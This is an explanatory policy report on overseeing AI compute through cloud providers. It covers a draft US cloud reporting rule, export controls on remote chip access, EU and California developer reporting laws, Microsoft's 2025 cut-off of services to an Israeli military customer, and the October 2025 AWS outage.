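Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity checks had no minimum size, so they covered even free trials and the smallest rented server. They also covered services such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers. A provider with good defences against abuse could apply for an exemption from the checks, but it would still have had to report AI training.

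### What would have triggered a report

A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with hacking. Knowledge included awareness that this was highly probable, and a provider could not avoid the requirement by choosing not to learn the facts. The standard was sensible because providers can see a customer's bill but not its code. A provider that leased 50,000 linked chips to an unknown foreign company could not credibly claim to be unaware that training was possible.

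The draft did not specify how large a model had to be to trigger the reporting duty, so providers commented on the duty without knowing its most important number. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed. It suggested that they might include the amount of compute used in pretraining, which would have left out compute used for any later reinforcement learning. It also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

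Some of the draft's worked examples dealt with arrangements that have since become common. An American company that invested in a foreign developer partly through cloud credits would have to report once it had reason to believe the developer would spend them on a model of this kind. If a company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company would report, not the building's owner. An overseer would then not have had to rely on building owners who know little about their tenants' computing.

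The report would identify the customer and its owners, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe any thefts or similar breaches in the previous four years and how the customer protected the model's weights. A provider could take the first few items from its own contracts and bills, but would have to ask the customer for the rest.

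| Event | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Provider reports a transaction | 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it |
| Foreign reseller reports to its American provider | 15 days |
| Provider passes on the reseller's report | 30 days from the transaction |
| Provider answers further questions or corrects a mistake | 15 days |
| Provider has to apply a ban or restriction on foreign accounts | No sooner than 180 days after the government's decision |

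Under these deadlines, if training started on the day the customer signed, a direct report would arrive about halfway through a 29-day run, and a report from a reseller's customer could arrive the day after it ended. That would be soon enough for learning who is building what, but the 180-day wait meant that the government could not have used this power to stop a run already under way.

An unintentional violation would probably have led to a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, the maximum would have been $278 million. A wilful violation could have led to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. On paper, the government had learned from the years when banks could ignore their reporting duty without being penalised.

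### The arguments for and against

The draft summarised 21 comments on Commerce's questions of September 2021. The comments concerned identity checks, not AI training, which was added to the plan two years later. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted record-keeping across a wide range of services to catch as much hacking as possible. Some opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the purpose.

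Critics replied that skilled hackers would get past the checks. Anyone with a stolen credit card and a false name can probably rent a small server. Renting 100,000 chips under a false name would be much harder, because that takes a negotiated contract.

Cost was the most common complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a provider would spend about 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, on designing its procedures, and then $39 to check each new account. But it could not say whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. The higher figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, nearly all of them small businesses, in case they also resold cloud services. The estimated total cost of the checks therefore ranged from $78,000 to $71.5 million a year. Even the higher estimate was based on only 1,000 new accounts per firm, which is surely far too few for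 Amazon.

Commenters also worried about privacy, and some asked Commerce to make the rule consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The bureau dropped national identification numbers, which the 2021 order had listed, from the information providers would collect. It kept the requirement to collect information from every customer, since a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking them all. Most of the people giving information would therefore not have been the foreign customers the rule targeted.

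Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. That would be much easier for a small business in Brazil that needs a web server than for a developer that needs a frontier training cluster, because most of the world's AI chips belong to American companies.

All of these objections are much stronger against checking every foreign customer than against checking the few who rent enormous clusters. Commerce had good legal reasons to put both requirements in one rule, since both orders addressed foreign misuse of American servers. But combining them exposed the cheap, narrow AI duty to complaints about the cost and breadth of checking all foreign customers. Egan and Heim's version, limited to customers near the frontier, would have avoided most of these complaints.

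### A draft that nobody finished

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation ended the duties on developers and cluster owners and the instruction to make cloud providers report AI training. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still have finalized the identity-check requirements.

The draft cloud reporting rule seems to have remained a proposal. It was still on the Department of Commerce's list of planned rules in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, records it as proposed but not enacted. The department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers its plans from November 2025 to October 2026.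 *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of the trade rules on the department's latest agenda, does not list the draft as pending, completed or withdrawn.

The draft's absence from the summary of trade rules doesn't prove that Commerce formally withdrew it, since the summary could have left out a rule about cloud customers. The draft is probably best described as dormant. Commerce did withdraw a different draft in March 2026, which would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

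Members of Congress have also proposed duties for compute providers. In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, published a plan to require companies that sold or rented out frontier-scale hardware to vet both American and foreign customers and report large purchases or use. A bill followed that December and lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme.

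### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Congress has shown more interest in the gap in export controls that first prompted Egan and Heim's proposal. The gap dates from a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American law could therefore block the export of a chip to Shanghai but not stop a company there from using the same chip in Malaysia through the cloud.

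The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit power to control remote use of restricted technology, including by requiring licences. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not. The House passed another version in January 2026. The bill would not itself require cloud providers to report what their customers are training.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect at once while the bureau continued to accept comments. The rule gets round the old opinion by controlling the chips rather than the computing service. Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country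 under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre already has its chips and takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that were supplying these customers before the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days to obtain one.

The threshold for significant computing power is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The score for one chip is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as follows:

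12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

On the assumptions used earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, and about a year to complete 10²⁵. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. The low limit makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a large run into small pieces, and the rule also adds together data centres that share work over a network. However, a customer renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies still appears to fall outside the rule.

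This rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which is a form of know-your-customer check. Ownership is easier to establish than whether a customer is training a model. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, software that chooses which products or videos to show people. To rely on that exemption, an operator has to know what its customer's chips are doing, which providers find difficult to determine.

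The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as computing arrangements in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the bureau's official term for AI.) A chip that stays in the United States is not exported, so a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia appears to fall outside the new licence requirement. The abandoned draft would have complemented the rule that took effect by covering that company as a foreign customer of an American provider.

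### Laws that make the developer report

The European Union and California put the reporting duty on the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer (called a "provider" in the Act) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. A developer usually knows well in advance, because it has to reserve the chips. Even without a notification, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

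California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to announce training runs. Its threshold is also high by current standards, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations.

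California also nearly imposed duties on compute providers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to promptly shut down the machines that customer was renting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly over its approach to regulating models, and the later law omitted the cluster provisions.

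| Measure | Who has the duty | Trigger | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 | Developer | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order of 2023 | Owner of a large cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second | Revoked January 2025 |
| US draft rule of 2024 | American cloud provider | Foreign customer training a large model; no figure set | Never finalised |
| California's SB 1047 | Operator of a large cluster | Customer renting enough compute for a covered model | Vetoed September 2024 |
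| EU AI Act | Developer | 10²⁵ operations | Duty applies since August 2025 |
| California's 2025 law | Developer | 10²⁶ operations | In effect since January 2026 |
| US rule of November 2026 | Chip exporter or data centre | About 760 H100s for companies based in China and certain other countries | In effect since November 2026 |

### What a second report would add

A cloud provider's report could not replace one from the developer, who knows far more about the model's training data, safety tests and capabilities. But if officials rely on developers alone, they may hear nothing from a company that ignores the law, or doesn't know about it, until it releases a model or an employee speaks out.

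With reports from both cloud providers and developers, officials could check one set against the other. A company that appears only in the providers' reports has rented many chips without declaring a large model. It may have an innocent reason, such as serving users, but officials would know which company to ask. They could also compare figures. If a developer declares 10²⁵ operations but its providers have billed it for enough chip-hours to perform 10²⁶, the difference needs an explanation.

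Like combined billing totals, the comparison is most useful for newcomers and much less useful for a company like Anthropic, which already publishes a good deal about its models. The second list is also less useful if it covers small suppliers poorly.

A company that appears only on the developers' list may be using its own chips, as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly do. The duty on cluster owners in Biden's order would have let officials check these companies' own declarations against the location and number of their chips, but not against what the chips were used for.

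## Microsoft's 2025 inquiry into an Israeli military customer

A cloud provider can investigate a customer without a reporting law because its terms of service already forbid certain uses. In 2025 Microsoft investigated Israel's Ministry of Defense and disabled some of the services it provided to the ministry. The inquiry was about stored phone calls, not AI training, but it is one of the few public cases in which a large provider tried to determine a customer's purpose without opening the customer's files and then acted on its findings.

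### Two reviews, two answers

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile intelligence from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages, according to a later AP article in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Microsoft conducted an internal review with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

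On August 6, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a much more specific report. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The reporters had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and it hoped to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

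Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

On August 15 Microsoft opened a second inquiry, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On September 25, 50 days after the newspaper report, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave employees the result in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The company had found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting" and had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity.

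Microsoft had promised to publish the factual findings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, covers them in only a few lines. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Covington's later work did not change the findings. The summary does not name the unit or give the amount of data.

### What the business records could show

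During the second inquiry, Microsoft and Covington relied on what Smith called Microsoft's own business records: financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. Most compute oversight proposals rely on a much narrower set of evidence, billing and usage records.

The leaked documents put the Israeli military's data in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes in July 2025. A bill can show how much data a customer stores and where, but not whether the files are phone calls, satellite images or payroll backups. The Guardian equated the total to about 200 million hours of audio, which assumes that all of the data is audio, at roughly 58 megabytes an hour. +972 Magazine acknowledged that nobody could tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. An email between a Microsoft engineer and an Israeli officer might show what the files contain. Microsoft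 has not disclosed which records persuaded it.

Some Microsoft employees may have known all along. Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in the unit, worked daily with the unit's engineers to build a separate area within Azure. One intelligence source told the reporters that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, so "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

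The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary was leaving after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) described the departure as a move to a new career in technology and AI. It is plausible that people withheld information from the first review, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

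The second inquiry also had more to work from, because the Guardian's allegations were, in Microsoft's words, "additional and precise". Investigators who know the military unit, the country and the type of file can look for an account that matches. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its own privacy commitments. Microsoft's records were therefore good enough to test a specific allegation, but nothing suggests that the company would have found grounds for one from those records alone.

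Both reviews followed press reports. Employees had been protesting for months, and in July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to examine how it monitored misuse of its AI tools. The digital rights group EFF argues that cloud providers should look for misuse themselves, because by the time a leak reveals it, the harm has happened. Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive work, more training, and a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances abroad, perhaps because an employee with a foreign clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a project is for. None of the published steps involves searching usage data for signs of misuse.

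Billing records would be more revealing for frontier training than for storage. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 11,500 terabytes costs $230,000 a month, which is easy to miss among a large provider's sales. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example costs about 600 times as much and takes 29 days. Few customers need that many linked chips for anything except training AI models or running them for users. But an overseer could learn little from the bill about whether a model was meant for hacking, just as the storage bill revealed little about the phone calls. The provider's engineers might know more, especially if they helped set up the cluster, but they might also be loyal to the customer or to the sales team.

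### Where the data went

The customer had moved its data before Microsoft cut off the services. In December 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the customer had transferred the data in August and called this "their choice", according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials had already told local media that the unit expected the decision and had backed up its data. The officials also said the decision had not damaged the military's capabilities, although they would have had reason to say so even if it had.

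Moving 11,500 terabytes over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take about eleven days. Nine days passed between the newspaper report and the start of the formal inquiry, and Microsoft left the services running for almost six weeks after that.

No one has publicly confirmed that the recordings reached Amazon's cloud. The claim that Israel planned to move them there rests on anonymous intelligence sources who spoke to the Guardian, according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 Magazine investigation. Microsoft's summary refers only to press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud. Amazon would not discuss its customers and said that it had no "visibility into their workloads". Globes later cited estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, but these concern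 defence computing in general, not the recordings.

Microsoft's part in the transfer is in dispute. The campaign group Eko complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft had unlawfully processed Palestinians' data. Eko cited employees who alleged that Microsoft had helped to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft said that the transfer "in no way impeded" its investigation. That may well be true, since its investigators did not intend to read the files, but a regulator who wanted to read them would have found that they had been moved.

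The customer may not have needed a new provider. The Associated Press asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from shifting the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not answer. A provider can detect a shift between subscriptions more easily than a move to a rival, because it holds the records for every subscription. Unit 8200 could also have bought its own hardware, which one source told +972 Magazine would have been considerably cheaper than using Azure.

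Amazon and Google may have given up the right to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Leaked documents describe a clause that forbids them to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their own terms of service, with heavy financial penalties if they do. They reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted such conditions. Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. If the documents are accurate, Microsoft's decision gave the customer a reason to move to providers with less power to restrict its use.

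The contract also reportedly requires both companies to tip off Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data and keep the order secret. They would do this by sending Israel a payment based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Amazon said it had no process for getting round its confidentiality obligations, and Google called any suggestion of illegality false. Any know-your-customer scheme would have to override such promises, or a customer reported as suspicious could be warned and leave before officials had read the report.

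### Cutting off a training run

A developer in the middle of a frontier training run would find it much harder to leave, because it would have to find another 100,000 chips. If it moved from Google's chips to Nvidia's, it would also have to rework its software. Unit 8200 needed storage, which is plentiful, and AI services for tasks such as translating calls, which other large clouds also sell. The developer's data would be quick to move. The saved state of a half-trained model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might take up 15 terabytes, at about 15 bytes per parameter, and the same link could carry it in 20 minutes.

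Cutting off compute should therefore work better against a developer than it did against Unit 8200, if it happens in time. If Microsoft had taken 50 days to act on a report about a 29-day training run, the run would have finished three weeks before the cut-off, even if the report had come out on the first day. By then the developer could have copied the finished model to another provider and run it there on far fewer chips than training required. A provider that wants to stop training has to decide within days, probably on weaker evidence than Microsoft had.

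The largest developers can also move to another provider. Anthropic rents from several, so if one cut it off, it could probably continue an important run elsewhere by using chips that had been serving its customers. A new developer with a single supplier would be much more vulnerable to a cutoff. Several providers would have to act together to stop a large developer, and in practice they would probably do so only on a government's orders.

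### Should a private company decide?

Many people who approve of Microsoft's decision might still be uneasy that Microsoft made it. Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, points out that private companies now hold a "kill switch" over government programmes, and asks where its use would end. If Microsoft objects to surveillance on Azure, should it also object when an intelligence agency uses Word or Windows? Security agencies may avoid private providers, particularly foreign ones, if they think a company could suddenly withdraw a service they depend on. Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, raised the same concern about the Israeli military's dependence on American technology companies.

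Smith answered that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the ministry had accepted them. Berger adds a better argument for letting companies refuse. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security and an agency's internal watchdogs may be weak, so a company that controls the infrastructure may be the only effective check.

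Smith's reply shows that Microsoft had the right to act, but not that it was a good judge of the case. Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. The ministry had a chance to show that it had used the services properly, but it had to make its case to Microsoft. The terms of service are also a weaker basis for this power than Smith implied, because a big enough customer can negotiate them away, as Israel reportedly did with Amazon and Google.

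Governments can also retaliate. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for "any lawful use", because it thought the phrase would allow fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred it from military contracts. Anthropic sued, with Microsoft's support in court, and won a temporary restraining order, as IHRB recounts. Anthropic was enforcing limits on its own model, but a cloud provider that cut off a project its government valued could expect similar treatment.

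The objection was relatively weak in Unit 8200's case because the unit could leave, which is also why the cut-off seems to have achieved so little. A provider would have much more power over a frontier developer that had nowhere else to find 100,000 chips, and the provider might also be the developer's competitor or part-owner. If governments want providers to use that power for AI safety, they should set the grounds for cutting a customer off in advance and let the customer appeal to someone other than the provider. The appeal would have to be quick, since an innocent developer could lose its place in the market if it had to wait a month.

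## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On October 20, 2025, less than four weeks after Microsoft deliberately cut off part of Israel's Ministry of Defense, a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) cut off thousands of customers. The fault occurred in Northern Virginia, AWS's oldest and busiest region, and disrupted services from Snapchat to online university courses. Engineers repaired the original fault in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen.

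Three days later, Amazon published a post-mortem explaining what failed, why, and what it would change. Gergely pointed out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that Amazon had taken four months to do this after a similar outage in 2023. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute. Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, later filled in some gaps in a conference talk. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

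### How a database lost its address

To reach a service over the internet, a program that knows only the service's name first looks up its numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. In the outage, this lookup failed for DynamoDB, a database that many customers use and many of Amazon's other services are built on.

DynamoDB's domain name points to hundreds of load balancers in each region, which distribute incoming requests among servers. The right mix changes constantly as Amazon adds equipment and shifts traffic, so Amazon automated the DNS entries. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for the region, listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, updates DNS to match the latest plan. Amazon runs a copy of the Enactor in each of three availability zones so that updates continue if one zone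 fails.

Late on October 19, Pacific time, two of these copies interfered with each other:

1. The first copy picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and started work. It repeatedly found that another copy had locked the entry it needed, so it waited and tried again.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second copy put the latest one into DNS.
3. The second copy then started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are far out of date.
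4. The first copy finally got its turn and replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its own old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and all the addresses went with it.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. From 11:48 pm, programs looking up the address of DynamoDB in Northern Virginia received a valid reply that contained no address.

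The next routine update should have fixed this within moments. But each update also saves a pointer to the plan it replaces, so engineers can go back to it. With that plan gone, the Enactor had nothing to point to and could not continue, according to Howard, and all three copies got stuck in the same way. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the Enactor. The team received hundreds of alarms, and the one that directly identified the cause got lost among them.

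Running the copies in separate zones gave no protection against a bad plan, because one plan covered the whole region. The fault also could not have happened with only one copy running. When Amazon designed the system, it considered separate address records for each zone but chose a single regional plan because that made capacity easier to manage.

### Nearly twelve more hours

Amazon restored the addresses at 2:25 am Pacific time, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the empty replies they had stored. By then other systems had broken. The times below are also Pacific and come from AWS. Virginia is three hours ahead, so much of the later disruption happened during the American working day.

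| Service in Northern Virginia | What customers experienced | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynamoDB | Could not make new connections | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| Sign-in to the management website | Many logins failed | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am |
| Support desk | Could not open or read support cases | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| New virtual machines | Failed to start, or started without a working network | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |
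| Network load balancers | Some connections failed | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm |
| Redshift, a service for analysing data | Some clusters stayed unavailable | Until 4:05 am on October 21 |

AWS starts a customer's virtual machine only on a physical server with an active lease. A management program checks each server every few minutes and renews its lease, which lets the program keep track of what the server is doing. The check needs DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out across the region while the database was unreachable. Customers trying to start new virtual machines then got a message about insufficient capacity, even though AWS had usable servers.

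When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Each attempt took so long that it timed out, and the program then queued another, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

An invented example shows how a program can run at full speed but stop making progress. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 50,000 servers each send one at the same time. The program handles the first 10,000 in time. The other 40,000 expire, but the program still processes them, and the servers' new requests go to the back of the queue. Those wait about 40 minutes, so they expire too. The program can recover only if the queue is shorter than 10,000 requests, which is its speed multiplied by the time limit.

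Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting the management program on selected machines, which emptied its queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am. But the system that connects new machines to the network had its own backlog, and new machines started without working connections until 10:36 am.

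Those half-connected machines caused the next failure. Load balancers test the equipment behind them and stop using anything that doesn't respond. They tested new machines whose network settings had not arrived, removed them, and put them back when a later test succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the testing system, which led to automatic failover between zones and took working equipment out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off automatic failover.

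At each stage, software designed to handle a few broken machines was responding to thousands of healthy ones that looked broken. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, argues that rushing the recovery would probably have caused new failures. That seems right for the later stages, when engineers were limiting requests. It is less convincing for the period from 2:25 to 5:28 am, when a tested way of restarting the management program might have saved a good deal of time.

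### What the outage would have done to a training run

AWS said that virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but a website on one of them could still fail if it couldn't reach its database. A training run depends much less on outside services than a website does, and a developer normally starts the whole cluster in advance. *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025), by Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against such events, found that businesses with fixed capacity had less trouble after the first phase than those that start more machines as demand rises.

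A training run could probably have continued until a component failed, which would not take long in a large cluster. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) notes that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart runs because components fail. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 machines and each machine fails once a year on average. About 15 machines would fail in the 11 hours before customers could launch new ones normally again. A developer with at least that many spares already running could continue the run. Without enough spares, the run might have to stop, and an idle cluster of this size costs $200,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour.

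Some Redshift clusters that were running when the outage began failed later because the credentials on their machines expired. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines but couldn't while launches were failing. Training software that replaces machines in the same way could turn a harmless delay into a stopped run.

Services that answer users' questions are more exposed. The AI search company Perplexity went down during the outage (Sayer, 2025). In May 2026, overheating in one Northern Virginia zone affected more than 150 online services, according to StatusGator's *AWS outage takes down more than 150 cloud services*. One of them, the AI company DataRobot, had trouble launching new work, but its existing work ran normally.

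An overseer could have lost control of a training run while the run continued. Once a server's lease had expired, the control plane could not properly shut down or restart the customer's machines on it until the server had a new lease, which for some servers took until 5:28 am. The usual controls could not have carried out a prompt shutdown of the kind that SB 1047 would have required. Amazon's staff could presumably still have cut the power or the network connection, but that requires a separate plan made in advance.

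The outage would also have hindered inspection, because many people could not sign in for the first hour and a half and some usage records could have arrived late. For example, AWS took until October 28 to fill the gaps in reports for customers of its call-centre service. Officials who want to rely on a provider's controls should therefore ask which ones still work when the control plane fails.

### Why customers in other regions noticed

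The faulty address belonged to one region, Northern Virginia, and AWS designs its regions to be independent. Some customers with systems in other regions still lost service because parts of AWS used worldwide depended on Northern Virginia.

Some customers outside Northern Virginia could not log in to AWS's management website, including those using the main password for their account. Redshift had a defect that made it look up users' groups in Northern Virginia wherever the customer was, so customers in every region whose logins relied on that lookup could not run queries for about an hour and a half. A company that had chosen Tokyo to avoid trouble in Virginia had no obvious way to discover this dependency beforehand.

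The support desk switched successfully to its backup in another region. But a system that holds account information then started returning incorrect data, which caused the support desk to lock out legitimate customers. The support desk's designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return incorrect data.

Unity's *AWS Service Degradation Affecting Parsec* reports that a fault in AWS's worldwide identity service prevented users from logging in to Parsec, the company's remote-desktop product. Unity counted 8 hours and 9 minutes of downtime over the day and ended the outage only by moving to a region in the western United States.

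The research firm Gartner's *Don’t Let the AWS Outage Erode Your Trust in the Cloud* is more favourable. It states that the incident was "completely confined to US-East-1", AWS's name for the region, and treats this as progress since an outage in 2021. The original fault was confined to the region, and customers with copies of their data elsewhere could still use those copies. But AWS itself reported failed logins and queries in other regions, so the incident's effects were not completely confined to US-East-1.

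Even without these hidden links, a fault in Northern Virginia affects many people. The region holds "orders of magnitude" more data than the nearest one, in Ohio, according to Doug Madory of the network analysis company Kentik, quoted in Fortune (2025). It is also usually the cheapest region. Of the 18 major outages since 2011 for which AWS lists a post-mortem, at least 11 happened there, including the last four. Some of this is to be expected of the biggest region, but its age and the number of other services that depend on it probably contribute too.

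*AWS outage* (2025), by Uptime Institute, a firm that studies and certifies data centres, says customers were responsible because they knew that a region could fail and chose not to pay for a second one. That is fair to a company that kept everything in Virginia to save money, but not to Redshift's customers in other regions, who could not have planned around a defect that Amazon had apparently missed.

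### Reach and cost

Downdetector, a website where people report faults, had received over 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies when the Associated Press covered the outage in *Amazon cloud outage takes down many online services around the world*, published by WCCB Charlotte. The count later passed 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations, according to Goodin (2025) in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. These totals don't measure how many people were affected, because one person can file several reports, and someone who doesn't notice that their bank failed to process a payment may file none.

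Parametrix's measure is better because it tests services itself. About 30% of the more than 7,000 providers it monitors had some disruption, almost double the share in a large Google outage four months earlier. McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025) reports that the fault affected 142 AWS services. Ohio State University warned its 70,000 students that course materials might be unavailable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website, and the UK authorities later cited the outage as a reason to act on cloud providers.

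Estimates of the cost differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Two days after the outage, Parametrix estimated possibly billions in lost business worldwide, Artemis reported. It later used its monitoring to estimate that American companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. Both estimates could be true, since the later one covers only American companies. Parametrix has a commercial interest in outages looking expensive, but it also acknowledged that the worst phase did less harm because it came at night in the United States.

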